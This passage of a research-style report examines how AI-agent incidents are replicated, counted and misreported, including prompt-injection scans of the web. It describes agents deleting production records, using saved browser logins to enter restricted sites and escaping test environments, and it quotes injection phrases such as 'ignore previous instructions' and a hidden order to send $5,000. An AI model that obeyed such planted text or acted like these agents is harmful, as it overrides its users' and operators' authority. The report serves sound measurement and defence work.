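These limits apply to the models as a group. Fifteen sessions are usually three sessions for each of five models, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 56% for one model with three harmless sessions. Pooling can also hide models that caused no harm. In the Replit replication, GPT-5.6-luna never erased the records in 66 sessions and GPT-5.6-sol never did in three, so all of the harm came from the other three models.

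### What makes a replication a fair test

A replication can produce a clear result and still be unfair. Wang and colleagues therefore set five conditions. The harm must be possible in the incident version and impossible in the control, and the two versions must differ only in the hazard. An agent doing the task normally must come across the hazard, and the builder must not add anything that the sources don't support, such as extra pressure to finish quickly. If the sources don't describe something, such as the system prompt, the builder fills the gap with something neutral.

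AI agents built the replications, models from other vendors reviewed them, and programs checked some of the conditions. Automating the work kept the cost to $3.28 per replication, including the tests on five models, but it also introduced errors. In a trial on 26 replications, the reviews and checks rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones.

In the best test of the builders, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. But the two versions agreed on whether an incident had repeated in only six of the 11 cases. The overall rates may therefore be more reliable than the result for any single incident, which can depend on which model built the replication.

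### What the 108 replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and report reproducing the harm in 89% of them. They count a replication as successful if harm occurred in at least one session, and the 89% includes results from several rounds of further attempts.

| Result | Replications |
|---|---|
| Current models caused harm significantly more often than in the control | 32 |
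| Current models caused harm, but the difference could be due to chance | 23 |
| Current models caused harm, with no control to compare | 2 |
| Only older or weaker models caused harm | 23 |
| Harm occurred only after changes to the replication | 16 |
| No harm in any round | 12 |

In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of 108 replications (53%). Only 32 (30%) gave statistically clear support to the suspected cause, and in five of those the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard. The 89% figure is broader because it reflects whether any of the models tested could be made to repeat the harm in some version of the event.

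The 16 later successes need care, because somebody who keeps changing an experiment until it works may end up testing something else. Wang and colleagues limited this risk by allowing only a few kinds of change, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report mentions, and by making the same changes to the controls. In five of these replications, an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, caused harm in at least half of the incident sessions and in none of 100 control sessions, so in at least those five, the changes had not made harm likely in the controls too.

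The strongest result is that each of the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, but in at most 1% of control sessions. Wang and colleagues also reran 15 replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. The same replications caused harm as in the main runs, and the controls caused none in 600 sessions.

The study supports fewer conclusions about real attacks because most of the attacks it collected are researchers' demonstrations. Sixty of the 108 replications include an attacker, but only 10 of the collected incidents were attacks that caused harm outside a test, and only two of those were prompt injections. The study is a preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it, although Wang and colleagues have released their code, replications and session logs.

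Attacks through malicious or altered components, such as a tool that the user installs, caused harm far more often than prompt injections did. In twelve replications of published prompt injections against products in use, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The component attacks caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model. A model can learn to distrust instructions in an email, but it has little chance of noticing what happens inside a tool that its user has chosen. In one of the component replications, a mail tool secretly added a recipient to every message, and GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all 30 repeated sessions.

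### What a success proves

A successful replication with a matched control shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm in the models tested. This is useful to anyone running a similar system, whether or not the original report was right. A company whose tests use the same database as its live site should give the tests a separate one, even if the deletion at SaaStr happened in some other way.

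Reproducing an attack doesn't show that the same cause produced the original harm. Replit's agent may have used a different model and had different instructions. The AI Incident Database's description doesn't say which command deleted the records, so running the tests is only one way it could have happened. Even small differences in the product can matter. Wang and colleagues ran the Replit replication three times in each of two commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both tools asked for permission and deleted nothing, but three sessions per tool are too few to show that they never would.

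Reproducing an attack with a high success rate doesn't establish how the original event happened. Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the June intrusion by an OpenAI agent into Australia's Medicare statistics site. The five models used a login saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions. This is strong evidence that agents will use a saved login. But OpenAI's quoted statement about the intrusion doesn't explain how its agent got in, so the real agent may have used another method.

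Some replications cover only part of an event. For the Hugging Face break-in, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would start using a shared message board that nobody had assigned to them. They gave 70 agents a task that half of them could not finish because another agent held the key they needed. When a configuration file listed the message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key asked for help there. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This supports the account of how the agents began to coordinate, but the replication did not test how they broke out of OpenAI's systems.

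Evidence from the original event can connect a replication to it. If Replit's logs showed that the agent ran the tests just before the records disappeared, they would establish what happened, and the replication would help explain why. For an attack, the logs would also have to show that the attacker's text reached the model, because a replication cannot establish that there was an attacker.

### What a failure proves

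A failed replication puts an upper limit on how often the harm occurs in the setup tested, but it doesn't show that the report was false. Aim and Microsoft both confirmed that the EchoLeak attack worked, yet Wang and colleagues could not reproduce it with any model they tried. When they tested Claude Haiku 4.5, it described the hidden instructions as an attack and refused to follow them. A database that deleted every report that failed to reproduce would lose EchoLeak, one of its best documented cases.

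Results from older models can help explain why an attack fails to reproduce. In 23 replications, none of the five current models caused harm, but an older or weaker model did with the same setup. These setups could therefore produce the harm, so newer models have most likely stopped making the mistake. That conclusion does not extend to the 12 replications in which no model caused harm.

Seven of those 12 involved deletions or cloud services, including a version of the outage that press reports blamed on Amazon's agent Kiro. The reports described the harmful command but gave few details of the conversation and tool results that led up to it. The builders had to guess these details, and a wrong guess could have left out whatever led the agent to act. Three others involved agents that left their test environments, and nothing in those tasks gave the agent a reason to take the harmful step.

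A simple check can reveal some of these problems. Wang and colleagues ran the replications with an inexpensive model told to follow every instruction it read, however reckless. It failed to cause the reported harm in 44 of the 51 replications where the current models had also failed to cause it, but in only six of the 55 where they had succeeded. If even a reckless model does no harm, the tester should suspect the setup before crediting the current models with good judgement.

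A model that read about a famous incident in training may recognise the test. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models identified only 12 of the 108, and those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest, so recognition probably had little effect on these results. It could matter more in a replication that copies the names and wording of a well-known case.

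Anyone recording a failed replication should therefore give the model and its version, the date, the number of sessions, the highest harm rate consistent with the result, and the parts of the setup that the tester had to guess. For EchoLeak, such an entry could be listed alongside the confirmation from Aim and Microsoft without contradicting it. If somebody later publishes the missing system prompt or tool settings, another tester can correct the guesses and repeat the test.

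## Sorting and counting the reports

Published totals of attacks on AI systems differ widely. The Agent Incident Registry, the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, held 487 records when they froze it for analysis on 5 September 2026. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a free dataset maintained by the GitHub user emmanuelgjr, has 7,725. The gap comes from the two projects' different choices about what to include and what to count as one event.

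### What one record stands for

The rules of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* allow entries for real breaches, published vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and the findings of authorised tests. The dataset also has one entry for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses, although a probe is a type of test rather than an event.

Kumar and colleagues are stricter, requiring an agent-specific mechanism, such as tool use or delegated authority, and excluding ordinary jailbreaks and deepfakes. Even so, not all of their 487 records describe attacks on AI systems. Some describe demonstrations or harm that agents caused without an attacker, and some apparently describe attacks carried out with AI, since "misuse" is one of the registry's categories.

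Anyone counting the reports also has to choose a unit. Suppose an attacker publishes three malicious add-ons for a coding agent that all exploit the same flaw. Forty companies install them, 12 of those companies lose passwords, and five news sites cover the story.

| Unit | Total | What the total is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 5 | Measuring press attention |
| Flaw | 1 | Deciding what to repair |
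| Malicious add-on | 3 | Deciding what to block |
| Company that installed an add-on | 40 | Estimating exposure |
| Company that lost passwords | 12 | Estimating harm |
| Campaign | 1 | Following the attacker |

The registry would give this campaign one record. Kumar and colleagues do the same for a coordinated security advisory, however many products it covers. This stops a single busy attacker from dominating the total, but gives very different events the same weight. Their record of 11,908 working credentials that researchers found exposed counts the same as the deletion of one customer's database at Replit. Any percentage from the registry is therefore a percentage of records, and a poor guide to how many people or companies suffered. A field for the number of victims would let readers count victims as well as records.

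A flaw that somebody later exploits may need two records. Kumar and colleagues add the second record only if the later attack has its own source and raises a separate question of harm. For example, if evidence emerged that a criminal had used EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, the attack would get a new record and the original record would still be classed as a demonstration.

### Merging reports of the same event

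Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic papers, and press and court records, and found 602 candidates. To identify duplicates, they looked for pairs that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, a vendor and date, or a similar title. A curator reviewed every proposed match, and the team merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Counting the duplicates separately would have made the total 24% higher.

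To be admitted, a candidate needed at least one web page that the team could retrieve, as well as the verbatim quotation. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so the team lists them separately and leaves them out of every statistic. Thirty of the admitted records rely on secondary reports because the original source was unavailable, and the registry marks them as medium-confidence.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* automatically merges two entries if they share a CVE, a source identifier or a web address, or if they have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. This is quick, as it must be for thousands of entries, but it can merge too many entries or too few. A roundup article that lists five unrelated CVEs could cause all five flaws to be merged into one entry. Two news stories about the same attack could remain separate if they have different titles and no CVE.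 A merged entry also takes the highest severity that any of its sources gave, so merging can raise the apparent severity but never lower it.

Duplicates are not a reliable way to estimate how many events nobody has found. Biologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. If they catch 100 fish, mark and release them, and then find 50 marked fish in a second catch of 100, the lake probably holds about 200. The method assumes that the second catch is independent of the first. Incident databases copy from one another and from the same news stories, so they overlap heavily even if most attacks stay hidden. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that they cannot tell from their duplicates how many events they missed.

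### Facts that nobody reported

Most reports leave some questions unanswered, and how researchers handle those gaps can greatly change a result. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't establish whether any safeguard worked, which leaves 97 records where they do. If safeguards had held in 20 of those 97 (an invented number, because Kumar and colleagues don't publish a figure), the success rate would be about 21% of the records with a known outcome, but about 4% of all records.

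- If the counter ignores the unknown records, safeguards held in 21% of cases.
- If the counter treats "unknown" as "no", they held in 4%.
- If the counter admits that any of the unknown cases could have gone either way, the answer lies somewhere between 4% and 84%.

Only the last answer accounts for the gaps, but its range is too wide to be useful. Even the 21% would be misleading, because people seldom report an attack that a safeguard stopped. Kumar and colleagues decided not to analyse this field or financial losses. They list the agent's access to tools as unknown in all 487 records.

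When only some of the labels are doubtful, a range can be more informative. In 380 records, Kumar and colleagues judged that the agent itself had acted, rather than been the target or advised a person who acted. Of these records, 33% involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. But 113 of the registry's judgements about the agent's role were debatable. Leaving those records out gives 32%, and assigning them to produce the lowest and highest possible shares gives a range of 27% to 42%. The doubtful labels therefore affect the share, but not enough to overturn the result.

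### Harm depends on how the report became public

Kumar and colleagues sorted their records by how each event came to light and asked how many involved realized harm.

| Route to publication | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure, usually of a flaw reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 | 1% |
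| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% depends almost entirely on how many records came by each route. If researchers disclosed twice as many flaws next year and the same proportion involved harm, the registry would hold 398 responsible disclosures, four of them with realized harm. Of 686 records in total, 186 would involve harm, and the overall share would fall from 38% to 27%. A newspaper could report that AI agents had become much safer, even though there would be two more harmful events than before.

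Part of the pattern comes from how people sort these events. If criminals had exploited a disclosed flaw, the curator would probably have filed their attack under "in the wild". The five exceptions show how fine the judgements can be. In one demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part, so it clearly affected real parties. Another demonstration counts as harmful because people downloaded something more than 30,000 times and companies used it in their code, though it is arguable whether a download is itself a harm.

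The table also shows that 87 of the 184 cases, or nearly half, involved no attacker, so someone interested in attacks should not quote the total.

Two weaknesses in the registry could affect these figures. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, which they acknowledge is a conflict of interest, and when they froze the data, outsiders could not yet request corrections through a process independent of the company. The labels also lack an independent check. One curator assigned or settled them all, and although a second person reviewed every record, that person could see the existing labels, and reviewers tend to agree with labels they can see. The registry therefore has no measure of agreement between coders like the one Bieringer's group calculated for its reporting scheme. But the gap between 84% and 1% is too wide for a moderate number of wrong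 labels to explain, and separating demonstrations from harm makes agents look less dangerous, which goes against a security company's commercial interest.

### How a few sources move the result

Kumar and colleagues also give a narrower figure. Of 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Because figures like this end up in presentations, they tested how much it depends on who happened to publish.

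The largest single source is Embrace The Red, an independent research website that supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding it raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, so agents would look more harmful if one researcher had published less. The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records, just over half, but only 14 of the 81 with realized harm. Excluding all ten raises the share to 40%.

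A standard margin of error does not account for this problem, because the usual formula treats the 336 records as independent. It gives a range of 20% to 29%. Kumar and colleagues also redrew their sample 10,000 times, including or excluding all the records from a website together, and the range widened to between 15% and 38%. Both ranges describe only what is in the registry, not how often agents cause harm in use.

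The same effect can create a convincing but false pattern. The middle column of the table below combines the registry's counts for responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

| How independently the agent acted | Records | From disclosures or demonstrations | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that answers a user | 83 | 92% | 8% |
| Agent that needs approval for important actions | 25 | 92% | 8% |
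| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 69% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 44% | 54% |

The steep rise in harm with autonomy in the last column disappears when the shares are corrected for how the reports were published. Researchers test assistants a great deal, and their tests rarely hurt anyone, so the assistants' share is low. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if each group had the same mix of routes to publication, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. This does not prove that autonomy is harmless. The corrected figures are rough because some combinations of group and route contain only one or two records, and nobody knows how many agents of each type were in use.

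### Why a total gives no attack rate

An attack rate is the number of attacks divided by the number of opportunities for attack. Opportunities could be measured in systems in use, tasks carried out, or hours run, but no public register has any of these figures. If the number of reported attacks on agents doubles in a year while the number of agents quadruples, the number of reported attacks per agent has halved.

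Reports are also only a fraction of attacks. The number of published reports is roughly

reports = systems in use × attacks per system × share noticed × share published

A database shows only the number of published reports, which can be the same at very different attack rates. For example, 10 published reports about 100,000 systems could come from 2,000 attacks, if operators noticed 10% of them and published 5% of those they noticed. They could also come from 200 attacks, if operators noticed half and published a tenth of those. The attack rate is ten times higher in the first case.

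The last two factors differ between companies and change over time, for example when a vendor improves its monitoring. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their registry to rank vendors.

Late disclosures also distort trends. The break-ins by Google's model in May 2026 and the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia in June, neither of which involved an outside attacker, became public in the second half of September. They would add to a September surge in a chart by date of publication, but would appear in May and June in a chart by date of event. A registry frozen on 5 September could not have included them. The most recent months in a chart by date of event are therefore too low, and a fall at the end of the line usually means only that the reports haven't arrived yet. It helps to store both dates and to say which one a chart uses.

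A company that searches its own logs, as Anthropic did, can give a rate, but only for the runs it searched. Anthropic's rate does not measure attacks by outsiders on systems in everyday use.

### What aviation does with voluntary reports

Aviation has dealt with the same difficulty since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of unsafe events from US pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the system and offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within 10 days, but NASA runs it. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that the FAA wanted an independent body with no power to enforce the rules to handle the reports, so that the people who sent them would stay anonymous.

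Even with these incentives, the FAA says the reports should not generally be used to work out trends or how events are distributed. Some people don't know about the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and an event that seems minor may go unreported. Most reports are not investigated, and the FAA notes that flight recorders show even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people may also report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA merges several reports of one event into a single incident, but still says the total cannot be used to work out how often such events happen.

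Surveys can also produce unreliable counts, even though the surveyor knows how many people replied. NASA surveyed pilots about safety incidents, and *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a review that found the results unfit for measuring rates or trends. A survey of companies about attacks on their AI systems would have the added problem that many victims don't know they were attacked.

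The FAA considers the voluntary reports very useful for identifying hazards, because one credible report is enough to show that something can go wrong. AI incident registries can serve the same purpose. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether agents follow instructions planted by an attacker. Every test involves an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records don't. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would never test whether its agent might delete a database unprompted. Even a few records without an attacker would be enough to show this gap.

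### Adversa's 35.3%

*Top AI Security Incidents* (2025), a report by Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI, says that prompt-based exploits account for 35.3% of "all documented AI incidents". The report's web page doesn't give the total number of incidents. It mentions "16 real-world cases", but no whole number of cases out of 16 comes to 35.3%.

The 35.3% figure probably comes from the 17 case studies that Adversa AI mentions in its announcement of the report, since 6 out of 17 is 35.3%. The report's other main figures also fit this total. It says that 70.6% of incidents involved generative AI, which is 12 out of 17, and that 35.3% involved technology companies, which is again 6 out of 17. Adversa does not confirm this calculation, and larger totals, such as 34, would give the same percentages, but 17 is the only matching number that it mentions.

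If so, the statistic means that six of the 17 cases Adversa chose to write about involved prompts. One case more or fewer would have moved the figure by six percentage points, so the decimal place is meaningless. A company choosing examples will naturally pick striking ones, and a customer talking a chatbot into a ridiculous deal makes a better story than a stolen password. The announcement nevertheless presents the figure as "35% of all real-world AI security incidents". Adversa's claim that incidents have more than doubled since 2024 also needs a denominator, and the two pages don't supply one.

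A much larger count gives the opposite result. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten greatest risks to applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, it collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. Software then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

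Prompt injection ranked first despite its low count because OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and only a quarter to the incident data. OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to stop prompt injections, so that few successful ones reach a database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried.

OWASP (2026) describes its data as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", but some of its sources are vulnerability databases, which list flaws rather than attacks. Adversa's cases and OWASP's records differ too much for either figure to confirm or refute the other. Prompt injection's share of real attacks on AI systems remains unknown.

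### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

The other statistic concerns attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on AI systems. It comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper by two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The paper examined 2,811 such attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

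This denominator is clear and large, but the problem is in the numerator. The paper lists eight criminal groups, with an attack count and a cited source for each.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page saying the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
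| BlackBasta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Web page about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on a group "powered by AI" |

The eight numbers add up to exactly 2,272, so Siegel and colleagues counted every attack by a listed group, whether or not the group used AI in it. If one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to correct a phishing email, this method would count all 815 of LockBit's attacks as AI attacks.

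The evidence that the groups used AI is also weak. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, points out that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. The table cites an advisory for four groups, which together account for 1,707 attacks, or three-quarters of the numerator. Judging by its title, the source for Akira is a prediction of what the group might do after the period under study. FunkSec has the most direct support, but its 74 attacks are only 2.6% of the total.

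As the figure spread, the wording grew stronger and each version moved a little further from what the researchers had counted. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to groups that use AI, while its summary says that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. By September, Sivesind (2025) was reporting in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that there had been "more than 2,272" of them.

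TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security specialists, including Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed it. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that companies that respond to break-ins find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates, and that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". People who investigate break-ins are a better source on this than a list of gang names. But knowing how an intruder got in does not show whether a chatbot helped write the malicious code or the ransom note, so the true share of attacks involving AI could be above zero without appearing in their data. The paper's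 count supports only the claim that eight groups suspected of using AI at some point carried out four-fifths of the attacks in one dataset.

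## Explaining why demonstrations outnumber recorded attacks

Counts of public reports don't measure how often attacks happen, but they do show that published demonstrations and flaws far outnumber published attacks. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues maintain, disclosed flaws and research demonstrations outnumber attacks and attempts in the wild by 285 to 110. Part of this gap exists because researchers who break into a product usually write about it, while attackers rarely do.

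The reason for the rest of the gap affects how a company should spend its security budget. The company may do better to spend the money on protecting passwords if criminals rarely attack AI models, but if they attack often and nobody notices, it should start by searching its AI assistant's logs.

### Five explanations and what they predict

People have offered five main explanations. Each concerns a different point where an attack could drop out of the record, between the attacker's first idea and a published report.

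| Explanation | Where the attacks drop out | What investigators should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords | Few attackers try | Few serious attempts, even where anyone can look for them |
| Demonstrations assume access that attackers lack | Few attackers are able to try | Attacks mainly on systems that strangers can reach |
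| Defences stop attacks | Many try, but few succeed | Many blocked attempts in operators' logs |
| Attacks succeed unseen | Many succeed, but few operators notice | Successful attacks in old logs, once somebody searches them |
| Victims stay silent | Operators notice, but do not publish | More attacks in confidential reports than in public ones |

All five explanations could be partly true. Outsiders can test the ones about cost and access to some extent, because attackers leave some of their attempts in public places. Testing the other three depends mainly on records that operators and victims hold.

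### The argument that real attackers guess

The best-known case for the first explanation predates today's AI agents. At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess" and did not see the attacks in the research literature as much of a problem. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that these people were right.

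A gradient shows how a model's answer would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A researcher who has a malware detector's weights can use the gradient to find a tiny change to a malicious file that makes the detector accept it. Many published adversarial examples come from this kind of calculation.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were hard to classify because they were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that specialists had known for decades.

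This is useful evidence because the pages came from real criminals and the detector was in everyday use. But the sample of 9,000 contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so it excludes any page a criminal had altered well enough to be confidently classified as harmless. The search of the AI Incident Database has a similar weakness, since journalists are unlikely to hear about a phishing page that got past a filter unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

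An attack that works on a model may fail against a complete product. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had several layers, and the early ones blocked large-scale attacks, such as sending many queries to learn how a model responds. Few messages reached the deep learning in the last layer. The system also delayed its decision and combined the results of several layers, so a spammer could not easily tell what had caught a message.

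Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks on machine learning and defences against them, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's working time.

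### Access to the model

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also supports the explanation about access, because an attacker needs the model's weights to compute its gradients directly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to systems that watch a network for intruders. An outsider doesn't have the model, and companies don't design these systems to answer outsiders' queries.

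But an attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. This takes more attempts than using gradients, but it remains possible unless the attacker has no way to see how the detector responds.

Some demonstrations also involve attacks that criminals have no apparent reason to carry out. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS, and considered what might limit the risk in practice. In some cases, academics had attacked systems in real use without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

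### What changed with language-model agents

An attacker can write a prompt injection in ordinary English, without gradients or the model's weights. The attacker may not need to query the model either, because an AI assistant that reads incoming mail will read the attacker's email. A thief also has more to gain from attacking an agent that can send files or make payments than from attacking a spam filter.

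The original claim about gradients may still be right. Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers have not yet used sophisticated attacks, optimised against a particular model, on a large scale. But that would no longer imply that attacking a model is expensive. If criminals still prefer phishing, that is more likely because prompt injections are unreliable or earn too little money.

A working stolen password gives a thief access almost every time, but hidden instructions on a web page work only if an AI agent reads the page, follows the instructions, has access to something valuable and can send it out. If each of these happened one time in ten (an invented figure), only one visit in 10,000 would succeed. An attacker can improve these odds by emailing a company known to use an AI assistant, but has to find such companies first.

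### Searching the web for hidden instructions

If attackers were using prompt injections widely, some should appear on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses. Many matches were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches using grouping and manual review.

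Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two services that catalogue internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. The researchers sorted these by purpose. An injection can have more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it return random numbers | 8,894 |
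| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

Website operators had put about 78% of the injections on their own sites, and most of the injections were aimed at programs that collect web content. A site owner who tells such a program to return random numbers is trying to disrupt an AI system, so this counts as an attack under a broad definition. But many owners are probably just trying to stop AI companies from taking their text. Only 13 injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were written to extract data, and nine of those were meant to obtain a system prompt.

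To estimate how many of the attempts found in the scan might succeed, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different injection. They presented each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for commercial models whose weights are not public and 8% for small open models given the page as plain text, which hides clues that the instruction was invisible to human readers.

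These trials measured whether a model would change its summary. The models had no tools, files or accounts, so the trials could not show theft or any other harm. Technical failures also partly explain the low rates. In about a fifth or more of the trials that gave the models a page with all its code, the text was too long and the model produced no answer, so it could not follow an injection.

### Google's scan and Unit 42's telemetry

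Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Google used phrase matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and helpful notes to AI systems. One trap sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google's example of data theft was a website author's experiment.

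Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. This is among the best evidence for the cost explanation, because attackers could have copied those prompts for free. Google suggests that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably even after an injection succeeded. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

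The number of injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the starting number, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google also counted pages, and a single person can publish hundreds.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. It says its telemetry, the data its products collect, shows attackers "actively" weaponising hidden instructions. It describes 12 cases, including a page with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account and another with instructions to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Of the injections in its telemetry, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past an AI content moderator. Unit 42 does not say how many injections these percentages are based on.

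The percentages are based on the instructions in each text. A hidden comment containing "delete your database" counts as attempted data destruction, whether or not its writer meant harm. Google found similar commands and thought them unlikely to succeed.

Unit 42's strongest evidence of criminal intent is a scam page selling "military glasses", which it reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement, hidden in several ways, and the scammer had labelled the methods in the code. Someone who takes this much trouble presumably expects an AI system to review the page. In a heading, Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertising review, but it writes in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against such a system in use. The case therefore shows a serious attempt, and a database should not list it as a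 successful attack.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on Google's scan and another by the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. One template, which tells an AI system to return the same text indefinitely, appeared almost exactly once on each of 1,018 hosts. But site owners who had copied the same server settings could produce this pattern as easily as criminals sharing a tool.

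### Where people expect an AI reader

Hidden instructions seem to be much more common where the writer expects an AI system to read them and has something to gain. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites research that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, more than a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough. Job applicants have good reason to think that software will screen their résumés and that a better score could lead to an interview.

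*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* also studied hidden text for AI systems on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that people mainly used it to direct their own agents. A scanner that counted every hidden instruction as an attack would therefore usually be wrong. It would probably also misclassify Unit 42's article, because the article begins with a message telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

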